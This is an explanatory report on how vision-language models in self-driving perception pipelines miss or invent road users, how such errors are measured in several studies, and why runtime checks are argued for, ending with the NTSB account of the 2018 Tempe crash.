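# Runtime safeguards against missed and invented objects when vehicles use language models to perceive the road

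## Language models in a vehicle's perception pipeline

A perception pipeline is the chain of sensors and software that turns raw measurements into a list of the objects around a vehicle, including where they are and how they are moving. Any car that brakes or steers by itself depends on one. Researchers and carmakers are now adding vision-language models (VLMs) to these pipelines. A VLM is a language model that also takes images or video and answers in text. Given a photograph of a junction, it may output that a cyclist is waiting beside a delivery van. It may also leave out the cyclist (a missed object) or mention a pedestrian who is not in the picture (an invented object). A runtime safeguard is a mechanism that checks or limits such output while the vehicle is driving. It has to work without ground truth, the human-checked list of a scene's contents that engineers use to score a model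 in testing.

The consequences of a perception error depend partly on who is driving. A person watching the road may still brake for a cyclist the software missed, but a passenger in the back of a robotaxi will not. With driver assistance, a human supervises and remains the driver, even when software controls lane position and speed. An automated driving system does the driving itself within set conditions, such as on certain motorways or in part of a city. On the industry's usual scale, Level 2 is assistance, and Levels 3 and 4 are automated driving. A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over, while a Level 4 system must not rely on one. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk by the driver-assistance supplier's chief executive, calls these steps eyes-on, eyes-off and mind-off.

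### From the sensors to the planner

A car is driving at 50 km/h down a city street. A delivery van has stopped half in the lane ahead. A cyclist is swinging out to pass it, a pedestrian is stepping into the road from behind it, and the traffic light further on is green.

Cameras record colour and shape, so only they can show that the light is green, but the distance to an object in a single image has to be inferred. Radar uses radio waves to measure how far away an object is and, from the shift in the echo's frequency, how fast it is approaching or receding, but it gives only a coarse outline. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of precisely positioned points without colour. The pedestrian behind the van may appear as a head and shoulder in the image, a handful of lidar points and a weak radar echo that is hard to separate from the van's.

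Detection picks objects out of these measurements and labels them. Tracking links the cyclist in this frame to the cyclist in the previous one to work out her speed and direction, and keeps her on the list if the van briefly hides her. Fusion merges the camera's cyclist, the radar's moving echo and the lidar's cluster of points into one object with one position. The order varies between systems, and some combine the sensor signals before they detect anything. The planner receives the list, usually with a forecast of where each object will go next, and chooses a path and a speed. It works from that list alone, so if the pedestrian is not on it, the planner can compute a path through the place where she is standing.

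*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, some of them at Mercedes-Benz, describes this division into separate modules as the traditional design and notes that errors accumulate at the interfaces. In the rival design, end-to-end driving, a single model learns to map sensor input directly to driving actions. Many current systems combine the two, which is one reason language models appear in such different places.

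### Detectors and vision-language models

Engineers train a conventional detector on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects from a fixed list of classes. The public dataset nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has 23 classes. For each object, the detector outputs a class, a box and a score between 0 and 1. In the street above, it might give the van 0.98, the cyclist 0.94 and the half-hidden pedestrian 0.41. The software discards detections that score below a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove the pedestrian. The class list is a harder limit, because the detector either labels a sofa lying in the lane as the class it most resembles or misses it.

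A VLM is not limited to a fixed list of classes. It might output that a man is unloading a refrigerator from a van and has left the ramp down, which no detector has the classes to describe. But that sentence contains no bounding box, distance or confidence score, and a sentence like "There are pedestrians" also omits how many there are.

In *BetterCheck* (2025), Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology gave three VLMs 500 front-camera images from a public Waymo dataset and asked for short sentences, each naming one type of object. One of the models, MiniCPM-V, often ignored the format, described a row of parked cars as lined up "like little soldiers", and sometimes reported objects in the wrong part of the image. Human annotators also had trouble with wording. Their agreement ranged from 50 to 80 per cent, partly because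 a pick-up truck could be called a vehicle, a car or a truck. The paper presents VLMs as surpassing specialised detectors such as YOLO in what they can describe. That may well be right about vocabulary, but the experiments compare the VLMs with one another and with human labels, not with a detector.

Engineers can restrict the format of a VLM's output. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026), Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues allowed seven kinds of object and required only a comma-separated list with one entry per object. A program could then compare each list with the ground truth. These rules remove the open vocabulary, which makes a VLM roughly a detector without boxes. Open-vocabulary detectors, which take a text prompt and return boxes and scores, fall partly between the two. Small VLMs are also unreliable on simple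 questions about objects, such as how many there are or what kind. The five that Mammen and colleagues tested answered between 35 and 50 per cent correctly on clean nuScenes images.

Response time is another concern. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues measured an average response time of six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut a seven-billion-parameter model's processing time from about 25 seconds per frame to about half a second on the same graphics card, by storing its weights in fewer bits and computing attention more efficiently. At 50 km/h, a car still travels about seven metres in half a second.

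Developers add language models to perception mostly to handle what a detector's class list leaves out. PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, gives as examples a barrel falling off a pickup, an emergency vehicle approaching from an obscured angle and a worker directing traffic through a construction zone. Each is rare, and together they are too varied for anyone to collect enough training images. In other cases, an ordinary object has an unusual meaning. Runwal and colleagues mention traffic lights carried as cargo on a truck, which a detector would be correct to label "traffic light" but a planner should not obey. They also mention a deflated ball on the road, which a vehicle has to tell from a shadow. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) investigate a related use, in which the links that such models learn between images and language concepts help to assess how safe a driving scene is.

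The remaining attraction of language models is that they can explain decisions. After an incident, an engineer can read and dispute a sentence about why the car slowed down, but can learn little from a box with a score. NVIDIA advertises this benefit for its Alpamayo driving models. Its developer page, *LLM Info*, describes a readable causal explanation that makes decisions open to inspection and audit. However, these explanations can be wrong, like any other model output. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged 50 of 150 such texts from Alpamayo 1.5 unreliable, most of them because they cited something that the camera images did not support.

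### Four places for the language model

A missed pedestrian has different consequences depending on where in the vehicle's software the language model sits.

A describer works alongside the detectors, adding words or labels to a scene whose boxes and distances come from other components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current example, a VLM that runs next to an encoder for camera, lidar and radar. In Waymo's illustration, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. The geometry permits driving on, but the VLM contributes a signal to turn around or take another route. Waymo's slides for the 2026 MLSys conference still show this arrangement. Kodiak's *LLMs Take the Wheel* reports that a VLM on board the company's trucks classifies scenes. The detectors may still find a pedestrian whom the describer omits, but a pedestrian it invents affects the driving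 only if the planner acts on the describer's output.

A language model that advises the planner runs slowly and sends guidance, such as to wait behind a van because it is unloading. Mobileye announced one in January 2026 that outputs no trajectory and stays outside the safety-critical loop. PlusAI (2025) runs a VLM on its trucks at one or two frames per second, with a separate fast system for anything urgent. Runwal and colleagues propose a similar observer that outputs only the word "Normal" or "Anomaly", and an anomaly hands the vehicle over to fail-safe software. An adviser's omission matters less in an emergency, when the fast system should brake anyway, than in a judgement such as whether to overtake the van, where missing a cyclist can make the advice wrong.

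A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained to output a driving trajectory as well as text. NVIDIA's open Alpamayo 1.5, with 10 billion parameters, produces a passage of reasoning followed by a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Its 2026 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and accepts input from up to seven cameras. A VLA does not have to output a list of objects, so the only sign of a missed pedestrian may be a planned path that runs through her. The reasoning text cannot reliably replace that list. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the stated reason for keeping distance was a lead vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the adjacent lane.

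A language model may also be used only in development and never run in the vehicle. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026) of the self-driving company Aurora use a VLM to infer a vehicle's make and model from an image, and from those the dimensions of the 3D box that a human labeller starts with. NVIDIA describes its Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud, not in the vehicle, and from which developers can train compact student models for the car's own computer. Although Alpamayo is a VLA by design, its student model is the one that would need checking on the road. Mistakes made in development reach traffic indirectly, through training labels and test results, and should be caught in data review. Runtime safeguards apply to the describer, the adviser and the VLA.

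### Precision, recall, catch rate and false-alarm rate

Researchers use the same terms to score the model that describes the scene (the captioner) and the model that judges the description (the checker), so their papers are easy to misread.

Recall is the share of the objects in the scene that a description includes, so missed objects lower it. Precision is the share of the objects in the description that are in the scene, so invented objects lower it. If a street contains a van, a cyclist, a pedestrian and a green light, and the description lists a van, a cyclist, a green light, a parking meter and a fire hydrant, recall is 75 per cent because three of the four real objects appear. Precision is 60 per cent because three of the five listed objects are real. The invented objects in this example are based on *BetterCheck*, in which the open model LLaVA repeatedly added parking meters and hydrants.

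A check does something else. It sorts whole outputs into those it flags and those it passes. Suppose that it judges 100 descriptions, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct description | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, 15 of 23, or about 65 per cent.

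Precision also depends on how often the captioner errs. If the same check, with the same two rates, processes 1,000 descriptions of which only 20 are wrong, it still catches 15 but now raises 98 false alarms, so about 13 per cent of its flags are right. Precision largely determines whether the check is practical for a vehicle that slows down at every flag.

The main self-checking studies in driving count the other way round. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations*, treat correct content as the positive class. A true positive (TP) is correct content that the check passes, and a false negative (FN) is correct content that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a hallucination, the field's word for made-up or unfaithful output, that the check flags; a false positive (FP) is one that it passes. Their terms therefore convert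 as follows:

- catch rate = TN / (TN + FP) = their "specificity"
- false-alarm rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − their "recall"

For the table above, their "recall" would be 72 of 80, or 90 per cent, and their "precision" 72 of 77, or 94 per cent. Both figures look reassuring, even though the check misses a quarter of the errors.

The published figures need the same conversion. In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues recorded 99.72 per cent precision, 91.43 per cent recall and 40.91 per cent specificity when GPT-4o checked its own captions. This means the check caught about 41 per cent of the wrong sentences and flagged about 9 per cent of the correct ones. Precision is so high because 99.6 per cent of the sentences were correct before any check. The paper also reports a recall of 78.04 per cent for GPT-4o, but that figure is for captioning and concerns road users missing from the captions.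 MiniCPM-V's captioning and self-checking figures are identical to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error, so converting them would not show how well the check works.

The 2026 study shows the opposite pattern. LLaVA described 1,000 images and GPT-4o checked the descriptions, with 57 true positives, 5 false positives, 305 true negatives and 633 false negatives in the first run. The check caught 305 of 310 hallucinated responses, a specificity of 98.39 per cent. However, it also flagged 633 of 690 correct responses, which gives a recall of 8.26 per cent and a false-alarm rate of nearly 92 per cent. The paper mistakenly defines a false positive as a hallucinated response that the check flags, but its arithmetic fits only the 2024 convention.

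Each of these rates also depends on what counts as a wrong output. In the same 2026 study, only 7.8 per cent of LLaVA's lists matched the ground truth exactly, so the 690 "correct" responses presumably met a looser standard. The 2024 experiments had clearer criteria. The group calculated each rate twice, first counting captions that included an invented road user as wrong, then counting those that omitted a real one.

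## What counts as a missed or an invented object, and how often models produce them

An object counts as missed only if it matters for driving and is perceptible in the scene. Researchers differ on details such as how much of a cyclist has to be visible and whether "vehicle" is an acceptable name for a truck, so the same model can look much better in one study than in another.

### Errors of other kinds

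A wrong count can also be a missed or invented object. If there are three cars ahead and the model lists two, it has missed one. In *Towards Systematic Qualification*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues classify wrong counts as a separate type of hallucination, but their formula counts each missing car as a missed object and each extra car as an invented one. The caption format in *BetterCheck* leaves out numbers, so counting errors don't show up. Some counting errors matter little on the road, such as leaving out one car in a parked row, but that error becomes important if the car is pulling out.

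A caption can also name every object correctly but put one in the wrong place. If a cyclist is to the right of a van and the caption puts her on the left, comparing object lists will not reveal the error. For the planner, this is both a missed cyclist on the right and an invented one on the left. Engineers can score such errors only if the output includes positions, and most outputs in the studies below do not.

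Sometimes a model returns no description at all. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks*, report that a model occasionally refused to process an ordinary street image because its provider's safety system wrongly detected prohibited content. They classify this as a third type of hallucination and say it hardly ever occurred. A refusal gives the planner no more information than a description that omits every object, but software can recognise a refusal at once, whereas an incomplete list looks like a complete one. The prompt in the 2026 study calls for an empty output when there are no relevant objects, so a blank answer caused by a fault would look like an empty street.

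Faulty reasoning about a real object is harder to distinguish from invention. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, includes scenes with a stopped car beside the vehicle's path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models sometimes described such a car as overtaking in the left lane. The benchmark's hallucination rate includes invented actions such as this as well as invented objects.

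*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats made-up actions as a separate problem, and two of its examples show how they differ from missed objects. In one clip, a motorcycle rides against the traffic towards the camera. The model CrashChat described a busy street with vehicles and people but left out the motorcycle, which is a missed object. In another clip, a car drives into the side of a tram. GLM-4.1V-Thinking's description included cars and a tram but reported a likely near-collision. No object is missing, so the description would pass a check that compares lists of objects.

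Tests also show that recognising an object and judging its importance are separate abilities. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar found that, at junctions, the open model Qwen2.5-VL answered 87 per cent of perception questions correctly but only 57 per cent of questions about hazards.

### Hard cases

Suppose a bus shelter carries a life-size advertisement showing a woman. "Pedestrian" is then an invented object, because nobody there can step into the road, while "an advertisement showing a woman" is correct. A model restricted to a short list of labels cannot give the second answer, so it has to leave the woman out. The wording of the question also affects which answers are correct. The 2024 pedestrian study uses two versions of its prompt, one asking about "a human or part of a human in this image" and the other about "a human pedestrian". For the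 poster, "yes" is arguably correct only for the first version.

A reflection shows a real road user in the wrong place. If a shop window ahead reflects a cyclist who is behind the car, "cyclist ahead" counts as an invented object at that position, even though the cyclist exists and may soon overtake. The eight rules that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues gave their models and annotators in 2026 do not cover reflections or posters.

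A half-hidden cyclist counts as missed only if the model could have perceived her. If her helmet and front wheel show behind the van, most people would recognise a cyclist, and a description that leaves her out has missed her. If the van hides her completely, no camera model can perceive her, so leaving her out is not a miss in the sense used here, although the planner still has to allow for someone emerging. Any cut-off between these two cases is somewhat arbitrary. The 2026 prompt excludes objects that "aren't clearly visible", while the wording "part of a human" includes a single arm, so the same omission can be correct in one study and an error in another.

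Calling a truck a "vehicle" is correct if a study distinguishes only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. If the categories include cars, buses and trucks, the label is vague but still true, and a program that matches words may record one missed truck and one invented vehicle. The 2026 study reduces this problem with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, but "vehicle" is a broader term than "truck", not a synonym. It makes more sense to treat such labels as imprecise unless the difference would change how the planner expects the object to move. For example, calling a cyclist a pedestrian could lead the planner to underestimate the cyclist's speed.

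Pedestrians on the pavement are the most consequential case. The 2026 rules told models and annotators to ignore everyone on pavements, so omitting a child standing at the kerb does not count as a miss. A model that lists the child breaks the rule, and the scoring program counts the real child as an invented object. A relevance test closer to driving would include anyone who could enter the vehicle's path before it has passed or stopped, but this is much harder to label because it depends on speed and distance.

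### Yes-or-no questions about pedestrians

The 2024 pedestrian study is the simplest of the Gothenburg experiments. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues took 17 driving scenarios from Waymo's dataset and 18 from PREPER CITY, a dataset recorded in Gothenburg. They kept only scenes with one pedestrian or one close group, mostly in daylight. They asked GPT-4V, running in the cloud, and LLaVA, running on a local computer, whether there was a pedestrian in the image. They also generated random answers for comparison.

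The paper gives recall (R) and the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The precision figures below come from solving this for P, which gives P = F1 × R / (2R − F1).

| | Recall, Waymo | Precision, Waymo | Recall, PREPER CITY | Precision, PREPER CITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 100% | 82% | 90.3% | 90% |
| LLaVA | 39.3% | 77% | 30.6% | 64% |
| Random answers | 48.3% | 78% | 50.0% | 71% |

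LLaVA missed the pedestrian in about six of ten Waymo images that contained one, which is worse than guessing. Its precision was 77 per cent, no better than that of the random answers. A random "yes" is right about as often as there is a pedestrian in the image, so roughly 78 per cent of the Waymo images must have contained one.

GPT-4V's perfect recall is also less impressive by the same comparison. A program that answered "yes" to every question would also reach 100 per cent recall, with a precision of about 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-4V.

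A further experiment in the same paper resolves this doubt. The team divided each image into four regions and asked about each separately. Only 427 of the 1,868 regions contained a pedestrian, so always answering "yes" would have produced mostly false reports. On the Waymo regions, GPT-4V had a recall of 98.6 per cent, and its precision works out at about 61 per cent. It was clearly responding to the images, but about four in ten of its "yes" answers were about regions without a pedestrian.

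These are answers to a direct question about one kind of road user. A model that describes a whole street has to mention any pedestrians without being asked about them.

### Captions of whole scenes

In their 2024 self-checking study, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had GPT-4o and LLaVA caption 1,840 images, half from Waymo and half from PREPER CITY. The annotations covered vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Of GPT-4o's captions, 94.5 per cent contained no invented road users, compared with 76.4 per cent of LLaVA's. The models differed little on omissions, with 77.0 per cent of LLaVA's captions and 75.1 per cent of GPT-4o's leaving out no kind of road user.

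The choice of images makes both models' results look better. In 1,236 of the 1,840 images, vehicles were the only road users. A program that always output "There are vehicles" would have omitted nothing in 67 per cent of the images. It would also have invented nothing in nearly 99 per cent, a better result than GPT-4o's. The other 604 images contained a pedestrian or a cyclist. The authors do not report how the omissions were distributed, but if nearly all of GPT-4o's occurred in those images, it left out at least one kind of road user in about three quarters of them. The authors warn that pedestrians and cyclists may be underrepresented. They also note that their scoring may have penalised a model for using an unexpected synonym, in which case the true number of omissions is smaller.

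*BetterCheck* used 25 Waymo images from each of 20 driving scenarios, covering day, night and several kinds of weather. The prompt asked the models to look carefully and mention every type of object, "especially people". Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had people compare the captions with Waymo's labels. Recall was 78.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 56.4 per cent for LLaVA and 25.6 per cent for MiniCPM-V.

The MiniCPM-V figure is doubtful because the same paper says that the model "does not seem to miss anything" and praises it for naming distant objects. The discrepancy may come from the team's decision to discard sentences of more than 50 characters. MiniCPM-V often wrote long sentences about several objects, and the missing road users may have been in them. The probable copying error in the model's results could also explain the discrepancy.

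The paper reports no false positives for any of the three models, and therefore a precision of 100 per cent. It attributes this to Waymo's careful labelling, arguing that a model cannot find a pedestrian, vehicle or cyclist whom the human annotators missed. A model may have no unlabelled pedestrians to find, but it could still invent one. In the same group's 2024 study, 5.5 per cent of GPT-4o's captions and 23.6 per cent of LLaVA's contained an invented road user, and half of the captioned images also came from Waymo.

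The zero is better explained by the label set. Waymo's labels cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, signs and unknown objects. They do not include fire hydrants or parking meters, so the comparison could not count the objects LLaVA invented most often. When annotators instead judged each sentence against the image, they found at least one wrong sentence in 28.1 per cent of LLaVA's captions, 12 per cent of MiniCPM-V's and 2.9 per cent of GPT-4o's. Neither count measures danger well, because an invented parking meter at the roadside would seldom change how a car drives, while an invented pedestrian in the lane could make it brake.

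The human judgements are also uncertain. The annotators often disagreed, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The paper describes their agreement as substantial for the road users that Waymo labels, so the recall figures are more trustworthy than the scores for individual sentences.

### Object lists and the normalised hallucination rate

By 2026 Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had replaced captions with lists. They selected 1,000 daytime front-camera images from the Boston part of nuScenes and tested LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5-preview on them. Because other researchers had found errors in the dataset's annotations, two people labelled the images again. Each labelled half and then checked the other's half, and they agreed perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 1). Agreement is easier to reach with a fixed list of labels than with free sentences, and checking existing labels is a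 weaker test than having two people label the same image independently.

The scoring treats the model's list L and the ground truth G as multisets, in which an item can occur more than once. The number of errors in an image is

H = |L \ G| + |G \ L|

where L \ G contains the items that are only in the model's list (invented) and G \ L those that are only in the ground truth (missed). The normalised hallucination rate is H / |G ∪ L|, the errors as a share of all the distinct items in the two lists together.

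Take a street with three cars, a bicycle, a pedestrian crossing the road and a green traffic light. The model outputs two cars, a truck, a bicycle and a green traffic light. Then:

- L \ G = {truck}, one invented object
- G \ L = {car, pedestrian}, two missed objects
- H = 1 + 2 = 3
- G ∪ L = {car, car, car, truck, bicycle, pedestrian, green light}, seven items
- normalised rate = 3 / 7, or about 43 per cent

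If the "truck" was actually the third car, one naming mistake accounts for two of the three errors. The formula also weights the missing pedestrian and the extra truck equally. A model could improve its rate by counting parked cars more accurately while still missing pedestrians, so the rate is better for comparing models than for judging whether one is safe.

The results were:

| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
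|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that match the ground truth exactly | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Normalised hallucination rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Missed objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Missed objects per image | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Invented objects per image | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The paper describes the totals for missed and invented objects as numbers of responses, but they must be numbers of objects, because 1,000 images could not have produced 2,862 responses with missed objects. A statistical test showed that the differences between the models were very unlikely to be due to chance.

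All three models missed more objects than they invented, by about two to one for LLaVA, six to one for GPT-4.5-preview and fourteen to one for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5-preview missed 532 fewer objects than GPT-4o but invented 98 more. A developer might accept that trade-off because a missed road user can lead to a collision, while an invented one usually leads to unnecessary braking. But unnecessary braking is also risky, particularly when another vehicle is close behind.

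The thousands of missed objects in the totals are not all pedestrians. If twelve cars are queuing and the model lists seven, the formula counts five missed objects, although any sensible planner could still detect the queue. The totals for invented objects are similarly flawed because they can include real people on the pavement. A breakdown by type of object would show how many of the missed objects were pedestrians or cyclists in the road. Recall cannot be calculated from the counts without the total number of objects in the ground truth, so the counts are not directly comparable with *BetterCheck*.

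Despite these differences in design, GPT-4o missed many road users in every Gothenburg study that tested it, and invented far fewer. LLaVA did badly on both errors. The balance between the two errors can vary, though. When GPT-4V had to answer yes or no about a region of an image, false reports were much more common than misses.

### Newer models

All the models in these tables were released between 2023 and early 2025. Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that counts missed and invented objects for a general-purpose model released in 2026. The Gothenburg error rates therefore show what can go wrong and how to measure it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a current model would miss a pedestrian.

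Some more recent studies come close to measuring these errors. Gangisetty and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to six open models, most of them from 2025. One part of the test covered road users' positions, their likely movements and the right driving response at nuScenes junctions. In that part, Moondream 2B was correct on 92 per cent of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 14 per cent of those whose answer was "no". SmolVLM showed the opposite bias, with 41 and 84 per cent. A model that tends to answer "yes" will confirm objects that are not there, and one that tends to answer "no" will deny real ones. SmolVLM still had an overall accuracy of 72 per cent, because most of the correct answers in the test were "no". Qwen2.5-VL had the highest overall accuracy, 79 per cent, but was right on only 51 per cent of the questions whose answer was "yes".

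*VLADriveBench* includes Alpamayo 1.5, a 2026 driving model, and ORION, an older one. With a pedestrian in the lane, Alpamayo's hallucination rate was 17 to 19 per cent, depending on the distance, and ORION's was 50 to 72 per cent. With a pedestrian crossing, Alpamayo's rate was below 5 per cent and ORION's was 32 to 55 per cent. ORION's rates exclude a phantom car that it repeatedly placed at the same coordinates, which the researchers filtered out as a known artefact. Alpamayo's lower rates suggest progress, but they combine invented objects with invented actions and do not count missed objects.

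*BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested MiniCPM-V-4.6, a later version of the model in *BetterCheck*, along with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, on 500 road images from Bangladesh. Human annotators judged 65 per cent of the images likely to cause hallucinations. The three models flagged almost none of these, with recall between 0 and 0.3 per cent. The test measured whether a model flags an image as misleading, not whether it describes the image wrongly, but the result gives little reason to expect that models will flag their own errors.

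### Why models miss and invent objects

A VLM generates each piece of text from both the image and the text it has already generated. After "There are several parked cars on the side of the street", the words "parking meters" are likely even if the image shows none. LLaVA's invented meters and hydrants fit this explanation, although *BetterCheck* did not test it.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, which tests reliance on such language patterns by removing the image. It covers 12 models under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of degradation such as fog, darkness and camera faults, and no visual information. On multiple-choice perception questions, GPT-4o scored 59.0 per cent with a clean image and 59.5 per cent with a black one. Human participants scored 93.3 per cent on the clean images.

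A typical question gives an object's coordinates in the front-camera image and asks whether the object is going ahead, turning left or turning right. An object near the centre of that image is probably a car travelling in the same direction, so a model can guess the answer without the image. LLaVA-1.5 chose "Going Ahead" every time. But Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters scored 60.0 per cent with the image and 23.5 per cent without it, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5 to 17.5 per cent.

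These questions assume that the object exists, so DriveBench does not measure how often models invent objects. It does show that models can give fluent, specific answers without visual evidence. Degraded images produced a similar result, with people's accuracy dropping considerably while most models' accuracy hardly changed. Many models gave more cautious answers only when the question mentioned the snow or the darkness. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy then fell by about 20 percentage points, and some answers stated that the object's motion could not be determined. Xie and colleagues conclude that models can detect poor image quality to some extent but do not acknowledge it unless prompted. A confident description from a vehicle's model in fog is therefore weak evidence that the camera image was good enough to support it.

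Gangisetty and colleagues found the same tendency in newer open models. Some still gave confident driving recommendations without an image, and with one they sometimes cited wet roads or blocked sightlines that were not there. All six models were more accurate on night scenes than on clear daytime ones. The researchers suggest this is because "yes" is so often the right answer at night, for instance to whether the driver should switch on the headlights. When they added artificial fog, rain and snow to clear scenes, Moondream changed its answer in 13 per cent of the image pairs, and PaliGemma, the most sensitive model, in 39 per cent. These are not error rates, because some answers should stay the same whatever the weather, but Moondream's low figure would be hard to explain if it relied heavily on the image.

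There is little evidence on whether models miss objects because they are small or far away, though this is an obvious explanation. A pedestrian far down the road occupies few pixels, and fewer still if the model scales the image down before processing it. None of the Gothenburg results separates misses by size or distance, and Xie and colleagues removed images from DriveBench in which overlapping or hidden objects confused GPT-4o, because people also found those images difficult.

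*VLADriveBench* sorts its results by distance, but only for hallucinations, which did not reliably become rarer as the vehicle got closer. Alpamayo 1.5's hallucination rate at a red light fell from 11.1 per cent at long range to 3.9 per cent close up. The rate barely changed with a pedestrian in the lane, and it rose from 1.4 to 21.7 per cent with a stopped car beside the lane, mostly because the model described the car as doing things it was not doing.

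The wording of the prompt can push a model towards either error. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) gives an example from a night scene in nuScenes. LLaVA was asked whether a bicycle was overtaking on the right and, if so, what the vehicle should do. There was no such bicycle. LLaVA answered that it could not clearly confirm one, but that "there might be a two-wheeled object on the right", and recommended slowing down slightly. This is only one example and proves little, but LLaVA partly confirmed an object that the question had introduced.

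In the adverse-weather part of their test, Gangisetty and colleagues found that models handled negated questions worse than rephrased ones. When they rephrased a question, answers stayed the same 79 to 87 per cent of the time. When they negated it, five of the six models scored between 37 and 52 per cent, around or below the level of guessing, while Qwen2.5-VL reached 73 per cent. On the nuScenes junctions, consistency was only 55 to 61 per cent even when the question was merely rephrased.

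The Gothenburg prompts may have had such an effect on the results above. The captioning prompt asked for all types of objects, especially people, which makes a model more likely to include doubtful ones. The 2026 list prompt told models to leave out anything not clearly visible, which makes omissions more likely and could account for part of GPT-4o's fourteen-to-one ratio. The group chose its final wording by trial and error and did not compare alternatives, so it is not known how much of that ratio is due to the instruction.

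## The argument that runtime safeguards are necessary

In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that safeguarding language models in a vehicle's perception pipeline is "unavoidable". In *Towards Systematic Qualification*, the 2026 follow-up, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues add that neither checks during driving nor tests before deployment are enough on their own. Neither paper sets out a formal argument, but the reasoning needs four premises:

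1. The models miss and invent objects at rates that matter.
2. These errors can reach a driving decision and cause harm.
3. Testing before deployment cannot exclude them.
4. A check during driving can catch enough of them, in time, and with a tolerable number of false alarms.

The first three premises show only that the model is unsafe on its own. A carmaker could accept all three and leave the model out of the car. To justify installing the model with a check, the carmaker also needs premise 4, an empirical claim about how well particular checks work. People who argue for runtime safeguards often take this claim for granted, perhaps because any check seems better than none.

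The error rates measured in Gothenburg support premise 1 for models released up to early 2025. Premise 2 needs evidence from the road.

### The Tempe crash

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues consider missing a road user worse than inventing one, because a missed road user can lead to "disastrous decisions", while an invented one makes the vehicle slow down unnecessarily. They don't cite any accidents, but a well-documented one shows how a perception error can end in a death.

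On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had computed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

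| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
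| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The company told investigators it feared false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard, because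 Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision altogether. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The software did not strictly miss her, because it listed an object at her position for more than five seconds, but its labels led the planner to predict the wrong movement. For most of that time, the effect on the planner was the same as if she had been missed. By a simple calculation, stopping from about 44 mph within Uber's braking limits takes roughly 40 metres, which the car covered in about two seconds. A correct label and path at the first radar detection would therefore have left more than three seconds to spare. The suppression took up one second at the end, when very little time remained.

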